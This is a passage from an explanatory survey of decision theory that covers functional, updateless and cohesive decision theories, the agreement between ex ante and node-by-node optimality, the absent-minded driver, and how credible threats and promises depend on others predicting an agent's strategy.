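Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares developed a closely related theory called functional decision theory. It treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that may run in several places at once, such as in the agent, in a copy of the agent and in a predictor's model. The agent chooses the output it would like the function to have in all of these places. MacDermott and colleagues write the value of a decision rule r as

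E[U | do(R = r)]

R is the agent's decision rule, and "do" again marks something set from outside. The formula does not include the agent's observations. The "do" also has a wider meaning than in causal decision theory, because setting the rule changes the behaviour of everything that computes the same function, even things the agent does not physically affect. MacDermott and colleagues call this logical causation.

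In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents run identical source code, and each must cooperate or defect. Both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each would do better by defecting if the other's choice were fixed. A functional agent treats its twin's choice as a consequence of its own rule, so it cooperates.

MacDermott and colleagues simplify the original theory slightly by having the agent choose the whole function. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, as in Dai's 2009 rule, the agent chooses only the function's output for its current observation. This agent is still updateless because it does not use the observation to rule anything out.

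Nobody yet has a full theory of logical causation. A researcher can measure physical effects with a randomised experiment, but MacDermott and colleagues point out that there is no known way, even in principle, to learn what would happen if a function had a different output. Dai's theory is similarly incomplete because it leaves its "mathematical intuition" unspecified. According to LessWrong, Soares has said that Dai does not accept the causal-graph approach and hopes for one closer to evidential decision theory, in which the agent conditions on a mathematical fact about its own output.

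The case for functional decision theory rests on problems like the transparent-box problem. According to the critical review *On Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares judge how rational a way of behaving is by how well it serves the agent, and people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars. The review argues that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more.

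### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham reached a similar rule from academic philosophy, without copies of programs or logical causation. A "comprehensive strategy" in Meacham's sense assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, where a decision problem consists of the agent's current beliefs, its current preferences and the acts available to it. The "cohesive expected utility" of a comprehensive strategy CS is

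CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

The sum runs over possible worlds w. The function iu gives the agent's initial preferences, and ic(w : CS) gives the probability of w under its initial beliefs if it follows the comprehensive strategy CS. The colon can be read as either an evidential or a causal "if". The agent performs the act that the best comprehensive strategy assigns to its present decision problem, which is the act it would have bound itself to perform, given the chance.

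Meacham stresses that the agent's evidence still affects its choice. The agent ranks strategies by its initial beliefs, but its current beliefs are part of the decision problem, so they determine which act the chosen strategy assigns.

"Initial beliefs" could mean several things. They could be the first beliefs the agent ever had, but Meacham finds this choice arbitrary. A more attractive reading is that they are the beliefs the agent ought to have if it had no evidence at all, which Meacham calls "ur-priors". They could also be the initial beliefs of an ideal person in the agent's situation. On the second reading, the agent in counterfactual mugging can rank its strategies as if it had no evidence, even though it was never actually in that position.

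Meacham also gives a second formula, for an agent that does not know what its initial beliefs were:

CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) × Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) × u(wⱼ)

Here cr(icᵢ) is the agent's current probability that its initial beliefs were icᵢ, and u gives its current preferences. This version uses only the agent's beliefs and preferences at the moment of choice, so it behaves differently from the original formula if preferences change. Under the original, Ulysses would sail past the Sirens and go home, because that is what he wanted at the start. Under this version, he would stay, because once he had heard the song he would rank his strategies by his new preferences.

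Both formulas value a strategy on the assumption that the agent will follow it. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at a bar but believes she will probably start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory tells her to go. Meacham lists this among the rule's counterintuitive results. An agent that follows the rule at every node will not drink, so the assumption is correct for that agent. But anyone who applies the rule to one decision and expects to break it at the next makes the naive planner's mistake.

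### Updating as a separate question

These theories differ in how the agent treats its observations and in how it connects its choice with the results. MacDermott and colleagues separate these two differences using mechanised causal graphs. An ordinary causal graph has a point for each variable, such as the decision, the prediction and the payoff, and an arrow from each cause to its effects. A mechanised graph adds a second point for each variable, representing whatever determines how that variable behaves. For the decision, the second point represents the agent's decision rule.

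In Newcomb's problem, the decision rule affects the payoff through both the decision and the prediction. The agent gets whatever is in the boxes it takes, and the predictor fills the second box in response to the rule. With transparent boxes, the prediction can also affect the decision, because the agent sees the result of the prediction before it chooses.

The graph shows what each kind of agent takes into account:

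- A causal agent cuts the link between the decision and the rule behind it, which closes the route through the prediction in both problems.
- An evidential agent keeps the link, so the route through the prediction is open in the original problem. With transparent boxes, seeing the result of the prediction closes it.
- An updateless agent chooses the rule and does not hold the prediction fixed. The route through the prediction stays open in both problems.

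To be updateless, an agent must choose among rules and also evaluate them without taking its observations as given. If it made only the first change, it would judge every rule on the assumption that the box in front of it was full, and would again take both boxes. Likewise, a responder that compared whole strategies with the $1 offer already fixed would find that the best were worth $1.

MacDermott and colleagues therefore classify decision theories by whether they are evidential, causal or functional, and by whether they are updateful or updateless. The six resulting theories make the following choices.

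| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful evidential | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateful causal | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful functional | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
| Updateless functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

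With transparent boxes, the agent's choice depends only on whether it updates. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the twins observe nothing before they choose, so they have nothing to update on, and the choice depends only on how the agent connects its choice with its twin's. An updateless causal agent still defects, because changing its own rule has no physical effect on its twin's.

The ultimatum game resembles the problem with transparent boxes, since the responder sees an offer that depends on its strategy. All three updateful responders accept $1. Updateless evidential and functional responders hold out for $9. An updateless causal responder also holds out if its strategy physically causes what the proposer knows, for example because the proposer inspects the responder's program before making an offer. If the proposer instead learned the strategy from something that existed before the responder,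 such as the design used to build it, the strategy would not cause the offer, and the causal responder would have no reason to refuse $1.

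## When the two procedures agree and when they differ

A van owner's plans don't affect the chance of finding a sign in the café window, so updateful and updateless owners both stay away when they see one. In the ultimatum game, the responder's plans determine which offer it gets, so updateful and updateless responders behave differently.

### Splitting the ex ante value

Choose a set of nodes such that every path through the tree passes exactly one of them, counting the end point of any path on which the agent never moves. The ex ante value of a strategy s is then

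V(s) = Σ r(h) × V(s | h)

The sum runs over the chosen nodes h. Here r(h) is the prior probability of reaching h, and V(s | h) is the expected payoff of following s from h onward, given everything the agent has learned by that point.

The van owner finds a sign with probability 0.48 and no sign with probability 0.52. After a sign, staying away is worth 1 and entering is worth 0.875. If there is no sign, the café owner is peaceful with probability 0.49 / 0.52, or about 94%, so entering is worth about 1.88. The best strategy is therefore worth 0.48 × 1 + 0.52 × 1.88 = 1.46, as before.

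The weights 0.48 and 0.52 depend only on the café owner, so the van owner can raise the total only by doing better at one of the two nodes. Doing better at either node always raises it.

### The agreement theorem

Two results hold when a single agent faces a finite tree under the following assumptions. Chance and any other players behave in a fixed way, whatever the agent's strategy. The agent's preferences never change, it remembers everything it has seen and done, it updates by conditioning its prior, and it maximises expected payoff.

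- Every subgame-optimal strategy has the highest possible ex ante value.
- Every strategy with the highest ex ante value is optimal at each node that it gives the agent some chance of reaching.

The proof of the first starts from the nodes at which the agent might make its first move. The agent has not acted before these nodes, so r(h) is the same for every strategy. A subgame-optimal strategy maximizes V(s | h) at each of them. Because the weights r(h) are fixed and non-negative, it also maximizes the weighted sum, so no other strategy has a higher ex ante value.

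To prove the second, suppose that s has the highest ex ante value and reaches a node h with probability r(h) > 0, but that another continuation from h would give the agent g more. Because the agent will remember having been at h, it can switch to that continuation there without changing its actions on any other path. The switch would raise the ex ante value by r(h) × g, which contradicts the assumption that s has the highest ex ante value.

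Conditioning on reaching h does not change how the agent ranks its actions in this case. The agent divides the probability of each remaining outcome by the same number, r(h). It also drops the outcomes it has ruled out, but these add the same amount to the ex ante value whatever it does at h.

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) states the theorem in terms of time consistency. A strategy is time consistent if an agent following it never reaches a point where switching to another strategy for the rest of the problem would do better. For an agent with perfect memory, a strategy is optimal in advance if and only if it is time consistent. In such problems, an updateful agent that waits until its turn to decide does as well as an updateless agent that calculates from its prior.

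The theorem allows an ex ante optimal plan to include bad choices at nodes the agent will never reach. Suppose someone offers an agent a dollar on each of two days. "Take both dollars" is worth $2, and so is "take the first dollar, then take the second, but leave the second if I left the first". The last instruction is bad, but it doesn't affect the plan's ex ante value because the agent never leaves the first dollar. Only subgame optimality rules out the second plan.

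The theorem extends to problems that go on forever if the agent has finitely many actions at each point and events in the distant future have little effect on its payoff. Subgame-optimal strategies then always exist, and the one-shot deviation principle still identifies them.

In the model that treats one decision maker as many selves, ordinary Nash equilibrium is too weak to single out these strategies. In the two-dollar example, the strategy "leave the first; take the second if I left the first, and leave it otherwise" is an equilibrium, although it is worth only $1. No single self can raise the payoff, measured from the start, by changing its own action. Taking the first dollar would mean losing the second, and changing the bad instruction for what to do after taking the first dollar would have no effect, because the strategy never reaches that point.

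### When somebody anticipates the action

Both halves of the proof assume that the agent's strategy does not affect how others behave. If another party knows or predicts the strategy, changing the action at one node can change what happens before the agent reaches that node, or on paths that never reach it.

Keep the rest of the agent's strategy fixed, and let a be its action at one particular node. Then

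V(a) = r(a) × W(a) + (1 − r(a)) × M(a)

W(a) is the node value of the action, r(a) is the chance of reaching the node, and M(a) is the average payoff on the paths that miss it. If nobody anticipates the action, r and M are the same for every a, so the action with the highest W also has the highest V. With anticipation, r and M can also depend on a. An updateful agent still compares only W, because it has already reached the node when it chooses.

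The table applies the formula to four cases. In the two-farmer example, suppose the neighbour's help raises the first farmer's payoff by 5 and returning it lowers that payoff by 2.

| Node and action | r | W | M | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van has entered: accommodate | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Van has entered: fight | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Neighbour has helped: do nothing in return | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
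| Neighbour has helped: return the help | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Second box is full: take both | 0.01 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Second box is full: take only that box | 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Omega asks for $100: refuse | 0.5 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Omega asks for $100: pay | 0.5 | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |

In each pair, the first action has the higher node value and the second has the higher ex ante value. The café's threat works by keeping the van away from a node the café would rather avoid, while the farmer's promise makes a good node more likely. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's answer has no effect on the coin, so the chance of reaching the node stays at one half. Paying is worthwhile ex ante because it raises the payoff when the coin lands the other way.

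A threat can be worth having even if it sometimes fails. Suppose that the café's plan to fight would cut the chance of entry from 1 to 0.5. The plan would then be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which is still more than the 2 that the café gets by accommodating. In general, when M is the same for both actions, a threat raises the ex ante value if

(r₀ − r₁) × (M − W₀) > r₁ × (W₀ − W₁)

Here r₀ and W₀ are the values for giving in, and r₁ and W₁ are the values for carrying out the threat. The left side is the gain from reaching the node less often. The right side is the expected loss from carrying out the threat when the agent does reach the node. An updateful agent at the node considers only the loss.

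Game theorists normally leave this effect out when they test for an equilibrium, because they hold the other players' strategies fixed and ask whether one player could gain by changing its own. The agreement theorem then applies to each player separately, so every Nash equilibrium strategy is optimal at the nodes reached in play. Empty threats can therefore occur only at unreached nodes, which is why Selten aimed his refinement at those nodes.

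Work on single decision makers usually makes the same assumption. In *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence* (2011), Huntley and Troffaes ask when an agent that plans everything in advance will make the same choices as one that decides at each node. They assume "act-state independence", meaning that the agent's evaluation of uncertain events does not depend on its decision, and they leave the other case aside. The assumption fails when there is a predictor, because the agent is uncertain about what the predictor has done, and what the predictor has done depends on what the agent would do.

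### The ultimatum game with a fixed offer

The formula directly gives the two answers in the ultimatum game. Suppose the responder refuses offers of $2 to $8 and accepts $9, and consider its answer to an offer of $1.

- If the proposer knows the strategy, accepting $1 is worth 1 × $1 = $1, and refusing is worth 0 × $0 + 1 × $9 = $9.
- If the offer does not depend on the strategy and is $1 with probability r, accepting adds r × $1 to the ex ante value and refusing adds nothing.

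Suppose a machine draws one of the nine offers at random with equal probability. The policy "accept anything" is then worth the average offer, $5. The policy "refuse anything below $9" is worth only $1, because it yields $9 one time in nine. An updateless responder calculates these values from its prior and accepts whatever it is offered, as an updateful responder would.

The two versions differ in whether the offer depends on a prediction of the responder's strategy. In both, the responder answers after the offer. Suppose the responder finds a dollar in a sealed envelope, which could happen in either version. If a machine chose the amount at random, refusing only costs the responder a dollar. If a proposer chose it after predicting that the responder would accept a dollar, a responder with a different strategy would have found a different amount.

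### When planning everything at once pays less

Choosing a whole plan does not guarantee a better result when a predictor is involved, because the result also depends on how the agent evaluates the plan. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz describes a game in which a causal agent does worse by choosing its whole plan at once.

In the first stage, the agent faces an empty transparent box and an opaque box. The opaque box contains $100 if a predictor expected the agent to take that box alone. The agent can take one box or both, or toss a coin to decide. The predictor always foresees the agent's choice, including the choice to toss a coin, but not how the coin lands. In the second stage, before learning what is in the opaque box, the agent bets on whether the predictor correctly foresaw the number of boxes taken. A bet on "correct" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "incorrect"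 wins $75 or loses $25.

Schwarz considers a version of causal decision theory in which an agent can choose an option only if it still looks best once the agent expects to choose it. If several options pass this test, the agent picks the one with the highest expected payoff.

An agent that takes the stages one at a time can take one box and then bet on "correct", for a total of $125. Since it will bet on "correct", taking both boxes would only make it lose the bet. But an agent that chooses both actions together cannot settle on this plan. Once it expects to take one box, it believes the $100 is there and the predictor expects one box, so taking both boxes and betting on "incorrect" would earn it $175. It cannot settle on that plan either, because an agent that expects to follow it should expect the predictor to have foreseen it. The only plan it can settle on is to toss the coin and bet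 on "incorrect", which is worth $75 on average.

Schwarz explains that choosing everything at once lets the agent get the most from the boxes it has been given, but also makes it likely that the predictor has given it worse ones. An agent that included the predictor's response in each plan's value would choose the plan worth $125. To get the benefit of anticipation, an agent that compares whole strategies must therefore also let the other party's behaviour vary with the strategy when calculating each strategy's value.

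### Changing tastes

A plan that looked best in advance may look wrong later for reasons other than anticipation. The agreement theorem also requires fixed preferences, perfect memory and the maximisation of expected payoff, and the two procedures can differ when any of these assumptions fails. All three hold in the ultimatum game, where the responder wants money as much after the offer as before it, remembers everything and maximises its expected payoff.

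The economist Robert Strotz gave the classic treatment of changing tastes in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). Suppose an agent values money received today at its full amount and money received on any later day at half. It can have $100 tomorrow or $150 the day after. Today these are worth 50 and 75 to it, so it plans to take the $150. Tomorrow the $100 will be worth 100 and the $150 still 75, so it will take the $100.

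Nobody else in this example responds to the agent's plan. The ex ante value and the node value differ because the agent calculates them with different payoffs. If the agent instead discounted exponentially, with each day of delay reducing the value of money by the same proportion, it would rank $100 and $150 a day later the same way whenever it compared them. Strotz showed that, without additional assumptions, exponential discounting is the only kind under which an agent will never want to revise its plan.

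Strotz considered two remedies for agents with other tastes. The agent can bind itself in advance, or it can find the best plan among those it will actually follow, as the sophisticated planner does.

An updateless agent waits for the $150 under Meacham's first formula, which uses its original preferences, but takes the $100 under the second, which uses its present preferences. In the ultimatum game, the responder refuses low offers under either formula because its preferences do not change.

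### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein invented a driver whose tastes stay the same but whose memory is poor. He sits in a bar, planning his trip home along a highway. Leaving at the first exit takes him to a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. Leaving at the second takes him home, for a payoff of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, for a payoff of 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

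If he continues with probability p at each intersection, his expected payoff is

p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 4 = 4p − 3p²

This is largest when p is 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing would give him 1, and always exiting would give him 0.

The puzzle begins when he reaches an intersection. Under his plan, he always reaches the first one and reaches the second with probability 2/3. Scaling these numbers so that they add up to 1 gives a probability of 3/5 for the first intersection and 2/5 for the second. He now considers continuing with some new probability p from here on, which is worth

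3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

This expression equals 1.6 if he keeps p at 2/3, but it reaches 1.8 when p is 1/3. He seems to have a reason to change his plan, although he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences have not changed. The only probability he would not want to revise is 4/9, and following it from the start would give him only about 1.19.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the planning and action stages involve different considerations but that there is no paradox. In their view, a driver at one intersection controls only what he does there, although the same reasoning will apply at the other intersection. He should therefore treat his behaviour at the other intersection as given.

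Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection.

- If he exits now, he gets 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.
- If he continues now and is at the first intersection, he can expect 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. If he is at the second, he gets 1. His overall expectation is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.

The two actions are worth the same, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Oddly, the value he places on the trip rises from 4/3 in the bar to 1.6 as soon as he reaches an intersection, even though he knew he would reach one. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) discuss this effect in *The Forgetful Passenger* and point out that absent-mindedness can change probabilities even without new information.

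Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, accepted this as one plausible reading but not the only one. A driver who changes his mind at one intersection will face identical circumstances at the next, so they questioned why he should treat the change as a single event. They also thought the puzzle was strongest when the driver cannot randomise. His best plan is then to always continue, for a payoff of 1. But when he reaches an intersection, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, so exiting seems to be worth 2.

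The reply by Aumann and colleagues does not resolve the difficulty in this version. If the driver plans always to continue, he wants to exit. If he plans always to exit, he knows he is at the first intersection and wants to continue so he can exit at the second. He wants to deviate from either plan, although one is clearly better than the other.

Wei Dai discussed the case in a LessWrong post also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*. At each intersection, an updateless driver works out that the best strategy is to continue with probability 2/3 and follows it, without needing to know how likely he is to be at the first intersection. In the comments, Dai called the updateless theory unsatisfying on this point as an account of belief, even though it gives the right decision.

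The proof of agreement breaks down because the splitting formula requires each path to pass exactly one of the nodes in the sum, but a driver who continues faces the same choice twice on one trip. The chance that he is at the second intersection also depends on the probability he chose for continuing. As with anticipation, the choice at a node affects the chance of being there, but here this is because the driver made the same choice earlier, not because anyone predicted it.

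### Forgetting what one has seen

Forgetting can cause problems even if the agent never faces the same choice twice. *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass, 2022) adapts another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples. Nature chooses left or right with equal probability, and the agent sees the choice. The agent can stop for a payoff of 2 or continue. If it continues, it forgets what nature chose and must choose left or right.

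| Nature's choice | Agent later chooses left | Agent later chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | −6 |
| Right | −2 | 4 |

The best plan is to stop if nature chooses left, and otherwise to continue and choose right. Its expected value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. But when nature has chosen left, the agent can see that continuing and then choosing left would give it 3 instead of 2.

Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, questions whether the agent could carry out this change. By the time it chooses left or right, it will have forgotten both nature's choice and its own change of plan. It will assume that it is following the original plan and choose right, for a payoff of −6. Battigalli therefore proposes a weaker test, in which an agent considering a change must expect to follow the original plan at every later node the plan might have reached. Every optimal strategy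 passes this test, but some poor strategies do too.

Piccione and Rubinstein answered that people can sometimes pass on an instruction without the information behind it. An officer may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to tell them whether to fire. Whether the agent can change its plan therefore depends on what it can carry forward, which the game tree does not show.

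An updateless agent avoids the problem if it can recompute its strategy at each node, but it can still go wrong when plans tie. Halpern and Pass change the payoffs so that the two sides of the game mirror each other, which makes two plans equally good, one for each side. An agent that cannot remember which plan it chose may pick left when it should pick right. A fixed rule for breaking ties would solve this, as it did for the two numbered copies in Dai's example.

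### Criteria other than expected payoff

Even an agent with perfect memory and fixed tastes can come to disagree with its own plan if it does not rank plans by expected payoff. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, study this problem for statistical rules, which specify in advance what a researcher or regulator will do for each possible set of data. Many of these rules are chosen by minimax regret. A rule's regret is how much worse it does, on average, than someone who knew the truth, and minimax regret selects the rule whose worst-case regret is smallest.

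In an example that Lim and Park take from the econometrician Jörg Stoye, researchers must choose between two treatments after a trial with 1,100 patients. The old treatment succeeded in 550 of 1,000 patients, or 55%, and the new one in 99 of 100. For a trial that assigns patients by coin flips, the minimax-regret rule scores each treatment by subtracting half the number of patients who received it from the number of successes, then selects the treatment with the higher score. The new treatment scores 99 − 50 = 49 and the old one scores 550 − 500 = 50. The rule therefore selects the old treatment, even though the new one's observed success rate is 44 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 2 points.

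The rule guards against worst cases in which the treatments differ by only about 2.3 percentage points. These cases matter when the researchers compare rules before the trial, but the data make them very implausible. The example is extreme, because fair coin flips would almost never divide 1,100 patients into groups of 1,000 and 100. In simulations with 1,000 patients, however, Lim and Park found that the rule conflicted with an ordinary significance test often enough to matter, especially when success rates were close to 0 or 1. They conclude that researchers are unlikely to follow the rule in such cases without an outside commitment device.

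The two procedures agree for a Bayesian with a single prior. The expected payoff of a rule is a weighted sum over the possible data, so the best rule takes the best action for each set of data. A worst-case payoff cannot be split up this way, because the state of the world that is worst for the whole rule may no longer be plausible once the agent has seen the data. Huntley and Troffaes find that the procedures can also agree without probabilities or numerical payoffs, but only under strict conditions, including that the agent can rank all its options, allowing for ties.

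Lim and Park propose restoring the weighted sum. The trial's researchers first decide how they will judge their options once they have the data, for example by the worst case among the states that are still plausible. They then average these judgements over the data they expect to see. This requires beliefs about which results the trial is likely to produce, but not a prior over every possible state of the world. The rule that does best on this average is also the one they will want to follow afterwards, and they can find it by backward induction.

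## Why the other side must know or predict the strategy

The updateless responder gets $9 only because the proposer knows its strategy. If the proposer mistook it for an updateful responder and offered $1, it would reject the offer and get nothing, whereas an updateful responder would accept and get $1.

A threat or promise works only if the other side expects the agent to carry it out. Updatelessness makes the agent willing to do so but doesn't create that expectation, and willingness alone gains the agent nothing. A bluff relies on the expectation alone: if the van owner wrongly thinks that the café owner enjoys price wars, the van owner stays away, even though the café owner would have accommodated the van.

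### How a strategy can become known

The most direct way to learn an agent's strategy is to read its program. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, imagines AI systems with some access to each other's source code, which they could analyse or run. In the ultimatum game, the proposer could learn the responder's whole strategy by running its program nine times, once for each offer. This becomes more complicated when both sides are programs that read each other. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, notes that running an agent's source code is sufficient but not necessary to tie a prediction to the agent's decision.

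Simulating a person is much harder than running a program. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, points out that engineers design digital computers so that their state can be copied, but quantum physics rules out an exact copy of a brain. A rough copy might not be good enough, because a person's decision can depend on whether they happen to recall an old memory or whether their pencil breaks during a calculation.

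A track record is easier to get, but updateful agents can also have reason to build one, and it shows only what an agent has done. If an agent's threats always work, it never carries them out, so its record doesn't show what it would have done if one had failed.

People also reveal their intentions without meaning to. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier called people "translucent" if others can judge their disposition to cooperate more accurately than by guessing, but without certainty. Topper makes a similar assumption and gives poker as evidence, since players would have no reason to study each other's faces if faces revealed nothing.

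Finally, someone who knows what type of agent they are dealing with can try to work out its strategy. *Open-minded updatelessness* describes an advantage that agents have in a race to commit if others know they are updateless. But knowing the type is not enough, because an updateless agent's strategy also depends on its prior and payoffs.

Agents have a motive to mislead others about their payoffs and strategies. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (Chen et al., 2022) studies a leader that learns a follower's payoffs and then commits to the best strategy against a follower with those payoffs. In one example, the follower gets 3 if it acts on its real payoffs and 4 if it pretends to have different ones. Online shoppers do something similar when they change credit cards to avoid personalised prices. An updateful responder would likewise gain by convincing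 others that it is updateless.

### How often the proposer must know

Suppose the proposer finds out the responder's strategy with probability r and otherwise offers $1. A responder that accepts anything gets $1 in both cases. One that refuses $1, and whose lowest acceptable offer is $k, gets $k from an informed proposer and nothing from an uninformed one, so its strategy is worth r × k. The best value of k is 9. Holding out for $9 is therefore worth 9r, and it beats accepting anything if

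9r > 1, or r > 1/9

Holding out earns more on average than accepting $1 if the proposer knows the strategy more than about 11% of the time. If the proposer knows it half the time (r = 1/2), holding out earns $4.50 on average, but the responder refuses $1 in the other half of its games.

When the responder sees the $1 offer, it can tell that the proposer is uninformed, since an informed one would have offered $9. It still cannot accept, because its strategy gives the same answer to every $1 offer, and if that answer were "accept", informed proposers would offer $1 too. If the responder had a separate way to recognise uninformed proposers, it could accept $1 only from them, and its strategy would be worth 9r + (1 − r).

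The threshold also depends on what uninformed proposers offer. If they offered $5, as many people would, a responder who refused only offers below $5 could get $5 from everyone. Holding out for $9 would then earn more on average only if r were above 5/9.

These calculations assume that the proposer either knows the responder's strategy or has no idea what it is. If the responder is translucent, the proposer can predict the strategy with some confidence, but not with certainty. Suppose the proposer thinks that the responder holds out for $9 with probability q and otherwise accepts anything. Offering $1 earns the proposer $9 × (1 − q) on average, and offering $9 earns it $1 for certain, so it offers $9 only if q is above 8/9, or about 89%.

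Weak signs therefore don't help a responder that makes such an extreme demand. If half of all responders hold out and the signs are right 80% of the time, a proposer that sees signs of a holdout is 80% sure it faces one and still offers $1. If only one responder in ten holds out, the signs must be right more than 98.6% of the time before the proposer gives in. A slightly smaller demand is much easier to make credible, because the proposer gives in to a possible holdout for $8 once it is 78% sure. If half of all responders hold out for $8, signs that are right 80% of the time would earn a holdout $8 in four games out of five, or $6.40 on average.

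### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit described the standard case in which an agent needs others to believe a promise. A hitchhiker is stranded in the desert without money. A driver offers a lift to town in return for a reward on arrival, but nothing will force the hitchhiker to pay. In Topper's version, rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the hitchhiker and the reward is $1,000. The driver can judge whether the hitchhiker would pay, and leaves behind anyone who seems to be lying.

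In town, paying costs $1,000 and gains nothing, so an updateful hitchhiker refuses. It knows this while it is still in the desert, and a perceptive driver knows it too. An updateless hitchhiker compares the two strategies from its prior. If the driver is right with probability p about both kinds of hitchhiker, then

- paying is worth p × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $999,000 × p
- refusing is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000

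If the driver is right 70% of the time, paying is worth $699,300 on average and refusing is worth $300,000. Paying is better whenever the driver's accuracy, p, is above 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, or about 50.03%.

This threshold is much easier to meet than 1/9, although it looks stricter, because a driver who tossed a coin would already be right half the time. A driver who knew the hitchhiker's strategy once in 2,000 encounters, and tossed a coin otherwise, would just about reach it. So little knowledge is enough because the prize is a thousand times the sacrifice, compared with only nine times in the ultimatum game.

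Topper and Casper both treat the hitchhiker's case as equivalent to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, since the agent sees the result of the prediction before it acts. Neal calculates that the corresponding threshold with an opaque box is 50.05%. This is slightly higher than the hitchhiker's threshold because an agent that takes one box always gives up the $1,000, while the hitchhiker pays only if rescued.

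The difference between the chances of rescue for somebody who would pay and somebody who would not matters more than the driver's overall accuracy. Let t and f be those two chances, respectively. Paying is better if 999,000 × t > 1,000,000 × f, which means that t must exceed f by more than about 0.1% of f. The hitchhiker would have a good reason to pay if the driver rescued 1% of those who would pay and 0.5% of the others, but no reason if the driver rescued 95% of both groups.

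### Noise in what the second mover sees

The hitchhiker's calculation assumes that the driver acts on the signs. Economists have found reasons to question this assumption in games where one firm moves first and a rival sees its move imperfectly. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) used the following game, whose payoffs resemble the profits of two firms choosing how much to produce.

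| | Follower produces little | Follower produces the usual amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leader produces a lot | leader 4.80, follower 2.40 | leader 1.60, follower 0.80 |
| Leader produces the usual amount | leader 6.40, follower 3.20 | leader 3.20, follower 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice, the leader produces a lot, the follower does best to produce little, and the leader earns 4.80. If they choose at the same time, the only equilibrium is for both to produce the usual amount, and the leader earns 3.20.

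Suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is sure that the leader will produce a lot, it treats any contrary report as an error and still produces little. But the leader could then earn more, 6.40, by producing the usual amount, so the follower would be wrong to be sure. The only equilibrium without randomised choices is the one in which both produce the usual amount, as if the follower had seen nothing. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first. More exactly, if the follower has a single best reply to each action, the noisy game has the same equilibria without randomisation as the game with simultaneous moves.

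Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion depends on leaving out randomised strategies. When the noise is small, there is also a randomised equilibrium close to the original outcome. In the example, the leader produces a lot 99% of the time. A report that it produced the usual amount is then equally likely to be true or false, so the follower has reason to take it seriously. The follower responds to such a report by producing little about 49% of the time and the usual amount otherwise. This deters the leader from producing the usual amount more often, and the leader earns about 4.78.

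Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on students, who played for real money against a new opponent in each of five rounds. With reports that were wrong 1% of the time, 13 of the 20 leaders produced a lot in the first round and 19 did in the last. With reports that were wrong 10% of the time, the number rose from 7 to 14. Inexperienced players in the noisier game behaved somewhat as Bagwell predicted, but the leaders recovered most of their advantage with practice.

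Later work also finds that the value of commitment depends on the assumptions. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, a small cost of looking at the leader's action also removes this value if the players are fully rational, but not if they make occasional mistakes. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, lets the follower choose how precise a signal to pay for and finds a randomised equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, study games with more players and show that at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the noiseless game approximately survives small noise, except for special payoffs.

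### From actions to strategies

In these games the follower gets a signal about an action, whereas the proposer and the driver get signals about a strategy. Bagwell's argument can still apply if we treat the choice of a strategy as the first move, but its implications for threats and promises differ.

Suppose the proposer is sure that the responder will refuse anything below $9 and ignores all signs to the contrary. It offers $9. The responder cannot gain by secretly changing its strategy, because it already gets $9 and never has to carry out a refusal. The threat can therefore still work despite the noise. But a proposer that is sure the responder will accept anything can likewise offer $1 and ignore signs of resistance, and a responder that secretly switched to refusing low offers would only lose its $1. All nine divisions of the money are equilibria, as they are when the players choose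 at the same time, and the noise prevents the responder from selecting the one it prefers.

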